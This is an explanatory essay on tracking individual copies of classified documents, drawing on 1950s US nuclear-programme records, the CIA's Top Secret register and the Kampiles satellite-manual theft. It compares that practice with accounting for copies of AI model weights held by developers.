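# Logging and tracing individual copies of sensitive information and model weights

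## What it means to account for a copy

Per-copy accounting is a method of protecting secrets. An organisation gives every copy of a sensitive document or file its own identifier, then records who holds it, where it moves and when someone destroys it. Governments built such systems for classified papers. Developers of advanced AI models now face a similar problem in tracking copies of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

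A ministry might print a report in 20 numbered copies and give each to a named official, who signs for it and locks it in a safe. If a thief takes copy 7, the next person who asks to see it will find out that it is missing. An AI company might keep the weights of its best model as a file on six servers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they are in use, describes developers running models on rented chips, in shared data centres and at sites far apart, from a file that stays the same through millions of requests. A thief who duplicates the file from one of the six servers leaves all six files unchanged, so checking that they are still there would not reveal the theft.

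The two cases differ because information is distinct from its copies. The information is the content of the report or the model, and a copy is one physical or digital instance of it, such as a numbered document, a disk or a stored file. Thieves mostly want the information rather than the copy that carries it. Stealing information kept on paper in a safe usually meant taking the paper, although a spy with a camera could photograph it and leave it there. Stealing a file almost never removes the original, because computers move data by duplicating it.

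### The records

Much of the historical evidence comes from the United States, where Executive Order 13526 classifies information by the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect from its disclosure. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

The central record is the register, the authoritative list of copies with the holder, location and status of each. An entry can be short. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Top Secret Documents*, the agency's security officer records a title, a serial number, a copy number and the date of receipt. The serial number presumably identifies the document and the copy number the particular copy, so even an entry this short distinguishes the information from its copies.

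A fuller model is the rule of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, which dates from 1973 and was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025). A central office gives every classified document a four-digit control number. The rule's example is 9006, in which 9 stands for 1969 and 006 for the sixth document of that year. The year digit repeats every decade, so the sixth document of 1979 would have the same number unless a clerk added something to it. One form then follows the document for as long as the agency has to account for it. Staff use the form as the register entry, the record of who has had custody and the starting point for tracing a missing document.

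The same form serves as a receipt, the signed acknowledgement that a copy has changed hands. Unlike a list of current holders, an unbroken chain of receipts shows who had the copy on any past date.

An inventory is a periodic check of the register against the copies that staff can find. At FERC, the Top Secret control officer carries one out every June, with a second cleared employee as witness. A copy is unaccounted for if it is in the register but nobody can find it. A thief may have it, but someone may also have misfiled it, or burned it and forgotten the destruction certificate, or the register may be wrong.

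None of these records covers a reader who never held the document. An official who signs for a report can show it to ten colleagues without the register changing. An access log fills that gap by recording who opened, printed, moved or decrypted something, and when. An earlier, paper version is the form that the Fish and Wildlife Service requires for each Top Secret item, which lists everyone who has had access to it and the dates.

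The last device is the marked copy, which carries a hidden difference unique to its recipient, such as a small change in wording or spacing. If the text leaks, the difference shows whose copy it came from. A number on a report's cover serves the same purpose, but anyone can remove it by tearing off the cover.

The US still applies most of the paper-era procedures for tracking copies to its most sensitive documents. Under the eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, the rule for US government contractors as of July 2026, a company that holds Top Secret material must by default number each item in a series, put copy numbers on documents, keep continuous receipts, take an annual inventory and have two authorised people destroy any item. A document must be recorded only once it is finished, leaves the site or is more than 180 days old, so a draft can go unrecorded for months. The rule also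 allows a contractor to show that Top Secret material held electronically on an approved system does not need individual numbers. This exception is directly relevant to AI because weights exist only in electronic form.

### Four things tracking might do

An organisation might track copies for four reasons: to deter people from taking or leaking them, to detect that one is missing, to identify the source of a leak, and to support a damage assessment, which establishes after a loss what the other side now has and what harm follows. Each case in the following sections is assessed against these four purposes.

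If tracking deters theft, it does so because people expect to have to account for their copies. An official who signed for copy 7, for example, knows that someone will ask to see it in June. Direct evidence of this effect will always be thin, because a theft that someone decides against leaves no record. US officials have nonetheless treated deterrence as a purpose of tracking, along with detection. When they drafted looser rules after 1994, they kept tracking where other controls were too weak to "deter and detect" unauthorised access, according to a status table hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

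The most direct use of registers and inventories is to reveal losses. How quickly they do so depends on how often inventories are taken. With one inventory each June, a paper that disappears in July may go unmissed for eleven months unless its holder happens to need it, and a foreign intelligence service that obtained it would have had months to use it. More frequent checks shorten the delay but take more staff time.

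Investigators identify who leaked a document by narrowing a list of possible sources. If a newspaper prints passages from the 20-copy report, they can start with the 20 holders listed in the register. The access records make this list longer but more accurate by adding everyone who read a copy without holding one. A marked copy can cut the list to one name, provided that the investigators obtain the leaked text itself and not a summary of it.

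Damage assessment is the least obvious of the four, and tracking can help with it even when it has failed at everything else. At FERC, any employee who learns of a loss must report it at once, and the control office then tells the department that wrote the document so it can assess the damage. This requires knowing which document is missing, and the register holds an unclassified description of each one. With model weights, whoever has the complete file has the complete model, so there is no need to work out which parts were taken. The open questions are which version of the model it was, whether the file was encrypted and, if so, whether the thief also has the key.

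### What model weights are

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the parameters of that function, the numbers that determine what output the model produces for a given input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good, and the result is a set of files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

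The size of those files is easy to estimate. Multiply the number of parameters by the space that each one takes. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company's 2026 model has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The real download is slightly bigger, at 1.56 terabytes according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. About 0.09 terabytes of the difference comes from the format, which stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 numbers. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for training, the same model would take 5.6 terabytes.

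A 1.56-terabyte copy fits on a single two-terabyte drive of the sort people buy for a home computer. But sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours, which is a long time to go unnoticed on a well-monitored network. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, considered the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders because it makes unauthorised duplication easier to monitor or prevent. RAND contrasted this with a model's architecture, the design of the function before training fills in the numbers, which is compact enough for an engineer to memorise.

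Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without contacting its developer, but they need a few other things. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, along with the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), an account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. RAND says a thief would need the architecture and computing power, but might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. It put the cost of computing for 2024 models at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These requirements are minor obstacles compared with the cost of training.

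Kimi K3 shows how fast independent use can begin. Moonshot published the weights in July 2026, and when Willison wrote about the release on 27 July, seven providers were already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Moonshot's remaining control over such companies is legal. Its licence requires any business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A company that ignored this clause might be taken to court, but the clause can't technically prevent it from running the model.

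Moonshot chose to publish its weights, which leaves per-copy accounting with no purpose. As RAND observes, securing particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it. Per-copy accounting is relevant to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. A thief who obtained those weights would have the same freedom as the seven providers, and no licence terms to follow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that the thief could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. The developer could not get the model back, for the same reason that nobody can recall an open one. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that copies of an open model that people have already stored or rehosted stay out of reach even after the hosting sites take it down.

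That report also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, not counting leaks by people who had received the weights legitimately. So there is little direct experience of how well a register of weights would work against a thief, and most knowledge of per-copy accounting comes from tracking paper documents and disks.

### Missing copies and extra copies

In the example of the 20 numbered reports, the holder of copy 7 could photograph every page one evening and return the report to the safe. When the control officer checks the register in June, copies 1 to 20 are all in their proper places. The inventory is complete and every entry is correct, but the photographs are a 21st copy.

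The central limit of this method is that an inventory looks only for the authorised copies listed in a register. It can reveal that a listed copy is missing, but not that an unauthorised copy exists. If the register lists 20 copies and the inventory finds all 20, even a careful comparison of the two will not reveal a 21st.

*Redefining Security*, the 1994 report of a US government panel called the Joint Security Commission, gives a version of the example in which 100 documents are all present in the morning and again in the evening, but someone copies them electronically at midday. The panel used the example to argue for abolishing most document tracking.

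Rule-makers had tried to bring extra copies into the system. FERC forbids anyone to reproduce a classified document without written permission from the security officer. A White House Office of Science and Technology Policy rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the control officer's records to cover all Top Secret documents, "including any reproduced copies". When honest staff need a second copy for a meeting, these rules help keep the register accurate, and fewer accidental omissions make a later search easier. The rules do not account for copies made by a spy, who would not ask for permission or report them.

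Much the same example applies to weights. The company's register lists six stored files, setting aside the difficult question of what counts as one copy inside a developer. An engineer with permission to read one of them copies it to a drive. At the next inventory, all six files are in place, and a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents, confirms that each is identical to the original. This check is better than any available for paper, where nobody compares every page, but it covers only the six listed files and does not detect the seventh on the drive.

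An extra copy has to be discovered some other way. The engineer had to read all 1.56 terabytes of the file to duplicate it, and an access log may show this if the system used to read the file keeps one and somebody checks it. Otherwise, the copy may turn up in public or with a rival. A hidden mark can then help to show which of the six files it came from, but only if the company had marked each file differently.

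## Numbered documents in the US nuclear weapons programme of the 1950s

In mid-1953 the office that ran US nuclear weapons production estimated that it held 53 million classified documents, and it could not find 840 of them. How far that low number can be trusted depends on what clerks did with each copy between printing and burning.

The office, Santa Fe Operations (SFO), was a field branch of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the atomic programme from the Army at the start of 1947. It supervised the laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, as well as the factories that made weapon parts. AEC papers from 1953 and 1954 set out who had to sign for reading a Top Secret document, how often its custodian reported on it and how staff destroyed it. Later Army and Navy rules describe the numbering and the register more fully, and probably resemble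 AEC practice.

### One copy, from printing to burning

Suppose Los Alamos finished a Top Secret report in January 1954 and printed 15 copies. A clerk would have given the report a serial number and numbered each copy, for example "copy 3 of 15". Army serial numbers ran in sequence through the calendar year, according to *Access, Dissemination, and Accountability*, an undated chapter of a U.S. Army regulation that refers to a 1981 agreement. An undated Navy training manual, *Control of Dissemination*, also describes listing the pages in each document so that a later check can reveal whether someone has removed one.

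A copy number is reliable for tracking a document only if everyone uses it. An older contractor rule, apparently from the 1990s and a forerunner of the one in the eCFR, requires the copy number on every receipt and other transaction record. An undated U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service rule forbids offices to add their own control numbers. If a copy had two numbers, a clerk could report it missing under one while it was on the shelf under the other.

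The next step was to enter the document in a register. Truman's *Executive Order 10290* (1951), in force during the 1953 count, required agency heads to appoint Top Secret control officers to keep these registers. Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10501* replaced it in December 1953 and kept the requirement, but left nuclear weapons data to the AEC's own rules. Under the later Army regulation, the minimum contents of an entry are the document's title, date and originator, the date it arrived, the number of copies received or made since, and what happened to each copy.

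Everyone who received a document or read any part of it had to sign its Atomic Energy Commission cover sheet, giving their office and the date. Staff of the commission's Division of Military Application signed one such sheet, on a form dated November 1953, in January 1954. The form states in capitals that it is not a receipt, so the custodian remained responsible for the document.

Under the Army regulation, people who could open the safe, or who regularly handled large volumes of Top Secret papers, did not have to sign the Army's version of this sheet each time. The Army put them on a roster and assumed that they had seen everything. Anyone investigating a leak would therefore have had to include everyone on the roster among the possible sources.

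When an agency sent a numbered copy to another agency, it sealed the copy in two opaque envelopes with a receipt in the inner one. The recipient signed the receipt and sent it back, so the sender knew to ask about the copy if no receipt arrived. Truman's order required receipts for Top Secret and Secret documents, left the choice to the sender for Confidential ones, and didn't require them for Restricted, a level that then existed below Confidential.

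Anyone who wanted more copies needed permission, which under the AEC cover sheet had to come from the official whose authenticating symbol was on the document or from someone higher up. In the Navy manual, the number of each new copy includes the number of the copy it was made from. The manual's example is "Copy 14/1 of 2", the first of two copies made from copy 14. If a duplicate turned up in the wrong place, investigators would know from its number whose copy it came from. The Army also told commands to set aside particular copying machines for classified work and, where possible, to have two people involved in each job.

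AEC custodians reported the Top Secret documents in their possession to a central office in Washington every 30 April and 31 October, so an honest custodian would report a loss within about six months. The cover sheet does not mention a witness, although other AEC rules may have required one. The later Army rule required a witness. Each month, control officers checked a tenth of their Top Secret documents alongside an official who had no responsibility for them. They had to see each document or produce proof of its transfer or destruction. Before changing jobs or leaving for more than 30 days, an officer had to complete a joint inventory of the documents. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a missing copy had disappeared before or after the handover.

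The Atomic Energy Commission's bulletin *Destruction of Classified Documents* (7 January 1954) describes how a numbered copy was destroyed. The authenticating official normally did this, but a custodian could do it with that official's written permission. The custodian either shredded and burned the pages and then pulverised the ash, or pulped the pages, in front of a witness approved by the security office. The custodian and witness had to verify the number of pages during the process and could sign the certificate only afterwards. Otherwise someone might keep one page of a 40-page report and certify that the whole report had been destroyed. The custodian kept one copy of the certificate, and the central office and the authenticating official each received one.

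The commission's rules were less strict for Secret and Confidential papers. Staff whom a site had authorised to destroy these papers could do so without a witness. According to the 1953 count, these rules covered far more papers than the stricter ones.

### From the Manhattan Project to the 1953 count

The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had controlled its documents less tightly. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, reports that in 1943 the director of Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, let people see written material if it would help them work more effectively or maintain security more easily. The laboratory's library kept a list of who could see all or part of secret documents, but nobody regulated conversation. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the library had a vault and a duplicating machine, so the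 staff who stored the documents could also copy them.

The project's official history, as quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*, records corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the procedures for handling classified material after September 1943, and more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaks. These figures cover the whole project, and many of the violations may have been trivial.

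A report by Santa Fe Operations on its work from July 1950 to December 1953 calls the document control problems it inherited from the Manhattan Project "considerable". In 1950 it was still mainly trying to get the AEC's minimum controls working at every site. By mid-1953, controls at Sandia, Kansas City and Rocky Flats went beyond the minimum and tracked individual documents down to Confidential, and in some cases Restricted. The office then published these figures, to which the last column adds the rate:

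| Level | On hand | Produced per year | Unaccounted for | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 21,069 | 7,470 | 2 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Secret | 5,245,083 | 1,451,355 | 580 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Confidential | 12,878,239 | 2,731,625 | 258 | 1 in 49,900 |
| Restricted | 34,900,681 | 11,422,638 | 0 | – |
| Total | 53,045,072 | 15,613,088 | 840 | 1 in 63,100 |

The figures for documents on hand and documents produced are estimates, although they are given to the last digit. They presumably include every copy, so 15 copies of a report would be 15 documents. Santa Fe Operations and its contractors employed about 31,500 people at the time, not counting some design and engineering staff. That is nearly 1,700 classified documents per person, with about 500 new ones per person every year.

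The overall rate, 0.0016 per cent, is the least useful number in the table because two-thirds of the documents were Restricted and the office seldom tracked those individually. Without the Restricted documents, the rate is 1 in 21,600, nearly three times as high. If Restricted documents had gone missing as often as Secret ones, about 3,900 would have been missing, and in most places no register would have shown the loss.

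The Confidential rate has a similar problem. It is less than a fifth of the Secret rate, although the controls on Confidential documents were looser. This is probably because fewer Confidential documents were on a register, so fewer losses were noticed, rather than because staff took better care of them. The Secret and Top Secret rates are therefore the best evidence of how well the system worked, and both are around 1 in 10,000. The Top Secret rate is based on only two missing documents, so chance could easily have halved or doubled it.

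The office reported a document as unaccounted for whenever staff could not locate it immediately, so the count would include a report in the wrong drawer. It added that such documents were generally misplaced inside secure areas rather than exposed to outsiders. This is plausible, and the office had presumably seen many documents turn up that way, but the count alone can't confirm it because nobody had yet found the documents in question.

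The 1953 table combines all of these possibilities in a single number. The US Department of Energy, the AEC's eventual successor, later separated them on a form. It asked staff either to explain why they believed a document was misfiled or destroyed without a record, or to report signs that someone had stolen, concealed or lost it in a way that broke the law (DOE 1993).

### The cost of tracking so much paper

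The office was searching intensively for the 840 documents. Because of the volume of paper, it decided to re-examine the whole system, but it did not conclude that it needed stricter controls. It wanted to end an "apparent widespread tendency to overclassify" and to make accountability "realistic and economical as well as effective". It was already saving money on security elsewhere, having gone from one guard for every seven cleared employees at its main sites in 1950 to one for every 17 in 1953.

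The work of checking documents depended heavily on their classification level, as a rough calculation shows. If a clerk needed one minute to find a document and tick it off, checking every Top Secret document twice a year would have taken about 700 hours, or a third of one person's working year. Checking every Secret document once would have taken 87,000 hours, a year's work for about 44 people. Checking all 53 million documents once would have taken more than 440 people working full-time for a year, and the office had only 1,624 staff, excluding contractors.

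Overclassification raises these costs without protecting anything that needs it. The Army Security Agency's *Safeguarding Military Information* (1948), a draft of Army rules, warned that overclassification delays documents and makes the people who handle them take classified information less seriously. Eisenhower's order called for keeping the number of copies small to reduce both the risk that the information would get out and the financial burden of protecting it.

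It is hard to tell how much progress the office made on its own. According to the report's summary chapter, Santa Fe Operations had materially reduced the tendency to overclassify, but the security chapter describes a "widespread tendency" to do so. In three years, the office issued more than 1,500 formal classification decisions and formally declassified 585 items from Los Alamos. That is a small number compared with the more than 15 million classified documents it was producing each year, although one item may have existed in many copies.

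Eisenhower's order abolishing the Restricted level on 15 December 1953 had a much larger effect. SFO's *Effect of Presidential Directive on Classification* put the remaining stock at about 18 million documents and annual production at about 4 million. The order probably reduced the work of keeping registers and inventories by far less than those figures suggest, since most Restricted documents had never been in a register. To reduce that work substantially, the government would have had to stop tracking Secret documents, which it did not do until the 1990s.

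### How much a low rate proves

The 1953 count is good evidence that custodians could produce the documents they had signed for, at least at the higher classification levels. If the registers were right and the checks were honest, at most 582 of the Top Secret and Secret originals the office tracked had been stolen and kept, and the true number was probably much lower. The register would also have provided the titles of the two missing Top Secret documents for a damage assessment.

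The ceiling of 840 applies to a single date, so it would not include a document that went missing in January and turned up in May, even if someone had photographed it in March. The number that staff lost track of at some point during the year must have been higher, perhaps much higher, given the effort that went into finding them.

The more serious limitation is that the Soviet Union's best-known sources in the wartime project did not need to remove any documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, both had legitimate access to what they passed on. A physicist who has spent months on a design can write down its main features from memory, so even a perfect count in 1945 could have found no documents missing despite both men's spying.

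Santa Fe Operations had reason to know this. The SFO summary that gives the figure of 840 also mentions the cases of Greenglass, his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius, and says that information released in those cases had opened up a fairly large field for possible declassification. The office doesn't seem to have connected the cases with the count, which it fairly described as a check on its documents.

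The signatures on the cover sheets might have been more useful than the inventory against a spy like Fuchs. Once he had confessed, investigators could have used them to establish which reports he had read, and so what the Soviet Union might have learned. The signatures would not have exposed him before then, because he was authorised to read the reports and his name would have been one of many. Investigators would also have had to search document by document, since each sheet stayed with its own report, and the sheets would have had to survive. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, more than three years after leaving Los Alamos. The later Army rule kept such records for only two years after a document was destroyed, so the list of readers for a report burned in 1946 could have been gone by the end of 1948.

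## The CIA's Top Secret register and the stolen satellite manual

In 1953, Santa Fe Operations could not find about 1 in 10,500 of its Top Secret documents. Two decades later, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) seemed to be missing about 1 in 8. *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976), an internal CIA study of classification, reported that the agency held about 129,500 Top Secret documents and that more than 16,000 of them could not be found.

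The two figures probably aren't comparable. In *Collateral Top Secret Control Program*, a memo to the head of the agency, Director of Security Robert Gambino (1978) called the 16,000 "substantially correct" but believed it came from a 1968–69 inventory by the Operations Directorate, which ran agents abroad. The study therefore seems to have compared an old count from one directorate with a current total for the whole agency. That directorate held more than 90,000 of the documents in 1976, so its own rate may have been closer to 1 in 6. With either total, the CIA was losing track of Top Secret documents at more than a thousand times the Santa Fe rate.

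### Dozens of separate registers

Each part of the CIA had a Top Secret control officer, who kept records of the documents there and handled any that arrived or left. The officers used different systems, and nobody combined their records. The CIA's *Case Study The Agency's Top Secret Control Program*, an undated internal account, describes the result as "in essence, no accountability". No central office knew where a given document was or made the control officers follow the rules on receipts, transfers and destruction.

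Suppose one office sent copy 3 of a report to another, which burned it a year later. The first office's card would still show that the second had the copy, and only the second office would know that it no longer existed. If the second office then lost the destruction certificate, copy 3 would remain unaccounted for, even though nobody had stolen it. Thousands of the CIA's missing documents may have gone missing this way.

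The signatures were unreliable too. Readers were supposed to sign a control sheet, but the CIA's 1976 study found that a secretary often signed for a whole unit, whose members read the document without signing. Staff also bypassed copy numbering by photocopying documents. During the congressional investigations of the mid-1970s, the agency gave investigators many unnumbered copies of Top Secret documents before it ended the practice.

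The register also left out cables and all codeword material, which the agency kept in special compartments open only to approved readers. The CIA produced about 1,100 Top Secret documents a year outside those compartments, known as "collateral" documents, whereas its reference service handled 444,870 disseminations of codeword material in 1975. The study estimated that perhaps a fifth of those were Top Secret, which would be about 89,000. Nobody had to log them or control the number of copies, and there was generally no record of who had read them. Although the codewords were meant to add protection, the most sensitive papers were tracked less closely than ordinary Top Secret ones.

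### A central database

In March 1973, after an audit by the inspector general's staff, the CIA moved responsibility for the register from its reference service to the Office of Security. The office assigned one professional and one clerical assistant to the programme. In 1975 they began to build the Top Secret Control Automated Data System, or TSCADS. The projected cost was 15 weeks of work at $680 a week plus $3,600 of computer time:

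15 × $680 + $3,600 = $13,800.

That is about 11 cents for each record the system held at the start. This cost did not include the work of control officers across the agency, who would have to look for the documents. When the database was running in July 1976, the Office of Security still had to persuade management to pay for staff to do that search.

The CIA's *Top Secret Collateral Documents*, a briefing that includes figures from 1984, sets out how the system worked. Each record covered one copy, which staff identified by a six-digit control number and a copy number. The first two digits gave the year and the other four the document, so control numbers would not repeat for a century. Other fields held:

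- the title, date, number of pages and number of attachments;
- the office or outside agency that had produced the document;
- the office that had received it, and when;
- the copy's current status and the date on which that last changed.

The fields named offices but not individual readers, whose names were on a green cover sheet. The sheet was part of a three-part form that the originating office filled in for each copy. The office sent the white part to the central control officer, who entered the copy in the database, and its own control officer kept the third part, a card. A second form recorded documents that arrived from elsewhere or moved between offices, a third recorded those sent to the archives, and couriers carried a six-part receipt. When somebody destroyed or downgraded the copy, the green sheet went back to the central office, which kept it for ten years, compared with the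 two years that the later Army rule required.

### Loading records that nobody had checked

The Office of Security started the database with about 130,000 existing records, some as old as the agency, without checking that the documents were there. Gambino wrote that his office expected errors until someone carried out a physical inventory. The office went ahead so that it could start controlling new documents at once, instead of leaving them in the old system for the several more years a full inventory would take.

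This was a reasonable choice for the new documents, but it made the old records hard to interpret. A record that a clerk had checked last week looked the same as one copied from a card written in 1949. If a document was missing, staff could not tell whether someone had taken it since 1975 or burned it in 1955. The database could have separated these cases by including the date someone last saw each copy. The briefing lists no such field, only the date of the last change in status, which might be decades old for a document that had never left its safe.

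Even the number of documents was uncertain. The office had to revise the control officers' first estimate of 120,000 because it left out copies, attachments and material in the archives. The 1976 study's total of 129,500 is so close to the 130,000 records in the new database that it probably came from there, which would make it a count of cards rather than documents.

The first agency-wide inventory began in 1977 and was due to finish by January 1978. The Office of Security extended the deadline by a year so that staff could search archives and stored records. By September 1978, 39 of the 53 control officers had finished. Gambino's memo almost certainly put the documents unaccounted for at about 7 per cent of the base, or about 9,100 of 130,000. The scanned text reads "about 71 of the base", but 71 documents would be far too few, since the CIA had just admitted that thousands were missing,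 and 71 per cent would be about 92,000, several times any other figure the CIA gave.

Gambino planned to move the records of missing documents into an inactive file. Staff would then investigate them and delete any that were duplicates or described documents already destroyed, downgraded or sent elsewhere. This would make the main list accurate, so a new loss would stand out. But a stolen document would go into the same file as thousands of clerical errors, and the office would have less reason to keep looking for it.

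### The position in 1984

On 30 January 1984 the database held 245,464 records, of which 12,554 (5.1 per cent) were for documents the CIA could not account for. But the total seems to include many copies that the CIA no longer had. The briefing also gives two figures whose labels have not survived, 50,588 and 22,798. They are probably the active documents in offices and the retired ones in the archives, since a breakdown just below them has columns for active, retired and unaccounted-for documents, in that order. The three groups add up to 85,940, so the other 159,524 records are presumably for copies that staff had destroyed, downgraded, declassified or sent to other agencies.

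Including those copies in the base understates the share that was missing, because the CIA was no longer supposed to have them. The CIA could not find 12,554 of the 85,940 copies it should still have had, which is 14.6 per cent, or about 1 in 7.

The losses were very uneven. The breakdown gives each directorate's share of the documents in percentages, from which the last column estimates a number:

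| Directorate | Control points | Active | Retired | Unaccounted for | Estimated number unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1 | 56% | 13% | 14% | 1,760 |
| Intelligence | 12 | 27% | 41% | 45% | 5,650 |
| Director's office | 13 | 9% | 32% | 12% | 1,510 |
| Administration | 16 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 250 |
| Science and Technology | 8 | 3% | 9% | 27% | 3,390 |

If the unlabelled figures are what they appear to be, Science and Technology could not find about half the copies it should have had, and Operations could not find about 1 in 19. Operations had only one control point, which may have helped, but Administration did nearly as well with 16. Operations had reduced its missing documents from more than 16,000 to fewer than 2,000, but it is unclear how much of that reduction came from finding documents and how much from correcting the records.

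By this time the CIA was checking the register more carefully. Each control officer received a list of the documents the database showed for that office and checked it against the documents themselves or the office's own records. Auditors then asked to see a random sample. The CIA's *OIS Weekly Report* for 17–23 August 1983 lists 37 audits as finished and 14 still to do. The inventory was still a weaker check than the Army's, because an officer could complete it partly from control records without seeing every document.

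The CIA's *OIS Weekly Report* for 23–29 August 1984 records that archive staff looking for the missing documents had gone through more than 19,000 jobs, or batches of records, in their disposal files and located 56 Top Secret documents. That was less than half of 1 per cent of the number missing in January. Most of the others had probably gone into burn bags years earlier without a certificate, but after so long nobody could establish that for any particular document, so the CIA could not rule out that a spy had taken some of them.

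### Copy 155

By then the agency knew that a spy had taken a Top Secret document. William Kampiles joined the CIA in March 1977 as a junior watch officer in its Operations Center, where he monitored reports from around the world. He wanted to work in covert operations but did not get the chance, and he resigned that November. Before leaving, he took a technical manual for the KH-11, a new photographic satellite. He carried it out in his coat, according to a retired CIA officer writing for ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances.

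The CIA had printed the manual in numbered copies, and the stolen one was number 155. Leslie Dirks, who ran the Science and Technology directorate, testified that the manual was for people who used the satellite's photographs and that it explained exactly how the system worked, including its limitations (Zimmer, 1978, *CIA Official Testifies at Spy Trial*). The copy was in a file near Kampiles's desk, and he was free to use it.

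The fullest account of what followed is Judge Walter Cummings's appeal court opinion in *United States v. Kampiles* (Cummings, 1979). According to the opinion, Kampiles travelled to Athens in February 1978 and met Michael Zavali, a Soviet intelligence officer, four times. The indictment charged him with delivering the manual's cover page, table of contents and first section on 23 February and the other seven sections on 2 March. Zavali paid him $3,000.

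Kampiles then told the CIA about the meetings himself. In late May or early June he wrote to George Joannides, a more senior employee he knew, and claimed to have fooled the Russians into thinking he would work for them. He seems to have hoped that the agency would hire him as a double agent. Joannides did not forward the letter until late July. CIA and FBI officers interviewed Kampiles on 14 August, and he confessed the next day, after failing two lie-detector tests. According to a government witness, Copy 155 was found to be missing only after he confessed, when a search of the Watch Office, the part of the Operations Center where he had worked, did not turn it up.

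According to an intelligence official cited in *Soviets Allegedly Got Spy Satellite Manuel* (Marro, 1978), the FBI already had some indication that the Soviet Union had obtained information about a US spy satellite, but did not know the source. The official said the CIA discovered that the manual was missing only after the FBI asked about it. The court's review of the FBI file found no mention of Kampiles before August 1978. The Director of Security acknowledged in *Sensitive Document Control* (Gambino, 1978), a memo written two weeks after the confession, that the loss had gone unnoticed for almost a year and had then come to light "only fortuitously".

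The loss was serious because the Soviet Union had apparently mistaken the KH-11 for a satellite that took no photographs. *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (Wilson, 1978) cites US officials who said that the satellite had photographed weapons that Soviet forces did not bother to hide for more than a year. After the sale, Soviet forces began moving some of those weapons out of view when the satellite passed overhead, though the officials could not be sure that the manual was the only reason.

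### What the copy number did and did not do

Kampiles's own letter led to the discovery of the theft and to his identification, and the copy number played no part in either. The number was more useful at the trial, where the government could show that Copy 155 was the only copy of the manual ever filed in the Watch Office and that it was no longer there. This matched his confession, as did the record of his travel and the $3,000 in his savings account.

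The number also gave the defence a specific claim to challenge. A colleague, Jacqueline Cooper, testified that she had seen a KH-11 document in the office in December 1977, after Kampiles had left. If that document was the manual, he could not have taken it, because the office had never had another copy. Under cross-examination she said that it looked like a different publication, a simplified handbook. Without a record of which copies the office held, her evidence would have been of little use to either side, because she might have seen any copy of the manual.

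Prosecutors had a harder time explaining why so many other copies were missing. NZPA-Reuter's *Secret satellite manuals missing* (1978) reported from the opening of the trial that the CIA had printed 370 copies and that 13 were unaccounted for, although the defence had heard the week before that 17 were. Zimmer (1978), in *CIA Employee Convicted of Espionage*, wrote that there were 350 copies, and that 16 were missing on 1 November besides Copy 155, which Kampiles took. The figures for missing copies are easier to reconcile than the print runs. Zimmer's figures also add up to 17 missing copies, and the CIA, which was still completing an inventory at the end of October, may have found four of them before the trial opened. By either account, between 1 in 20 and 1 in 30 copies were missing.

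Kampiles's lawyer, Michael Monico, told the jury that if everyone waited long enough, Copy 155 might turn up too. He argued that the CIA had panicked about its missing documents and wanted someone to blame. The jury convicted Kampiles, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison. But Monico's argument about the register was fair, because when a dozen or more other copies are missing for no known reason, one more missing copy is weak evidence of theft.

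The missing copies would also have made the FBI's earlier investigation harder. If only manual number 155 had been missing, a suspected leak about the KH-11 would have led investigators straight to the Watch Office. With 17 missing, they would have had to follow up each one.

### Better records for fewer documents

Kampiles took Copy 155 itself, so a good register could have revealed the loss. Either nobody checked for the copy or nobody acted on the result. TSCADS may not have included the manual, since documents about spy satellites normally carried codewords and the database left out codeword material. If the manual was left out, correcting all 130,000 unverified records in the database would not have protected the KH-11.

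The CIA kept better track of its NATO documents, a collection probably far smaller than its main register. The CIA's *OIS Weekly Report* for 29 December 1982 to 4 January 1983 states that, in the annual inventory at the end of 1982, staff accounted for every Top Secret NATO document by seeing it or finding a record of its destruction. A destruction record is weaker proof than the document itself. Still, the agency was using much the same method for its own Top Secret papers, thousands of which it could not find at the time.

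After Kampiles's arrest, the agency applied stricter controls to a small part of its holdings. On 1 September 1978 its deputy director, Frank Carlucci, ordered each directorate to identify the documents whose loss would do the most damage, store them separately and make a named person responsible for them. In the replies filed with Gambino's memo, the Science and Technology directorate listed manuals for its collection systems but left out most cables, contracts and satellite imagery reports. The directorates interpreted the order so differently that officials called a meeting in October to explain which documents it covered. The programme required an inventory at least once a year, and the staff who managed the budget for all US intelligence agencies planned one every 90 days.

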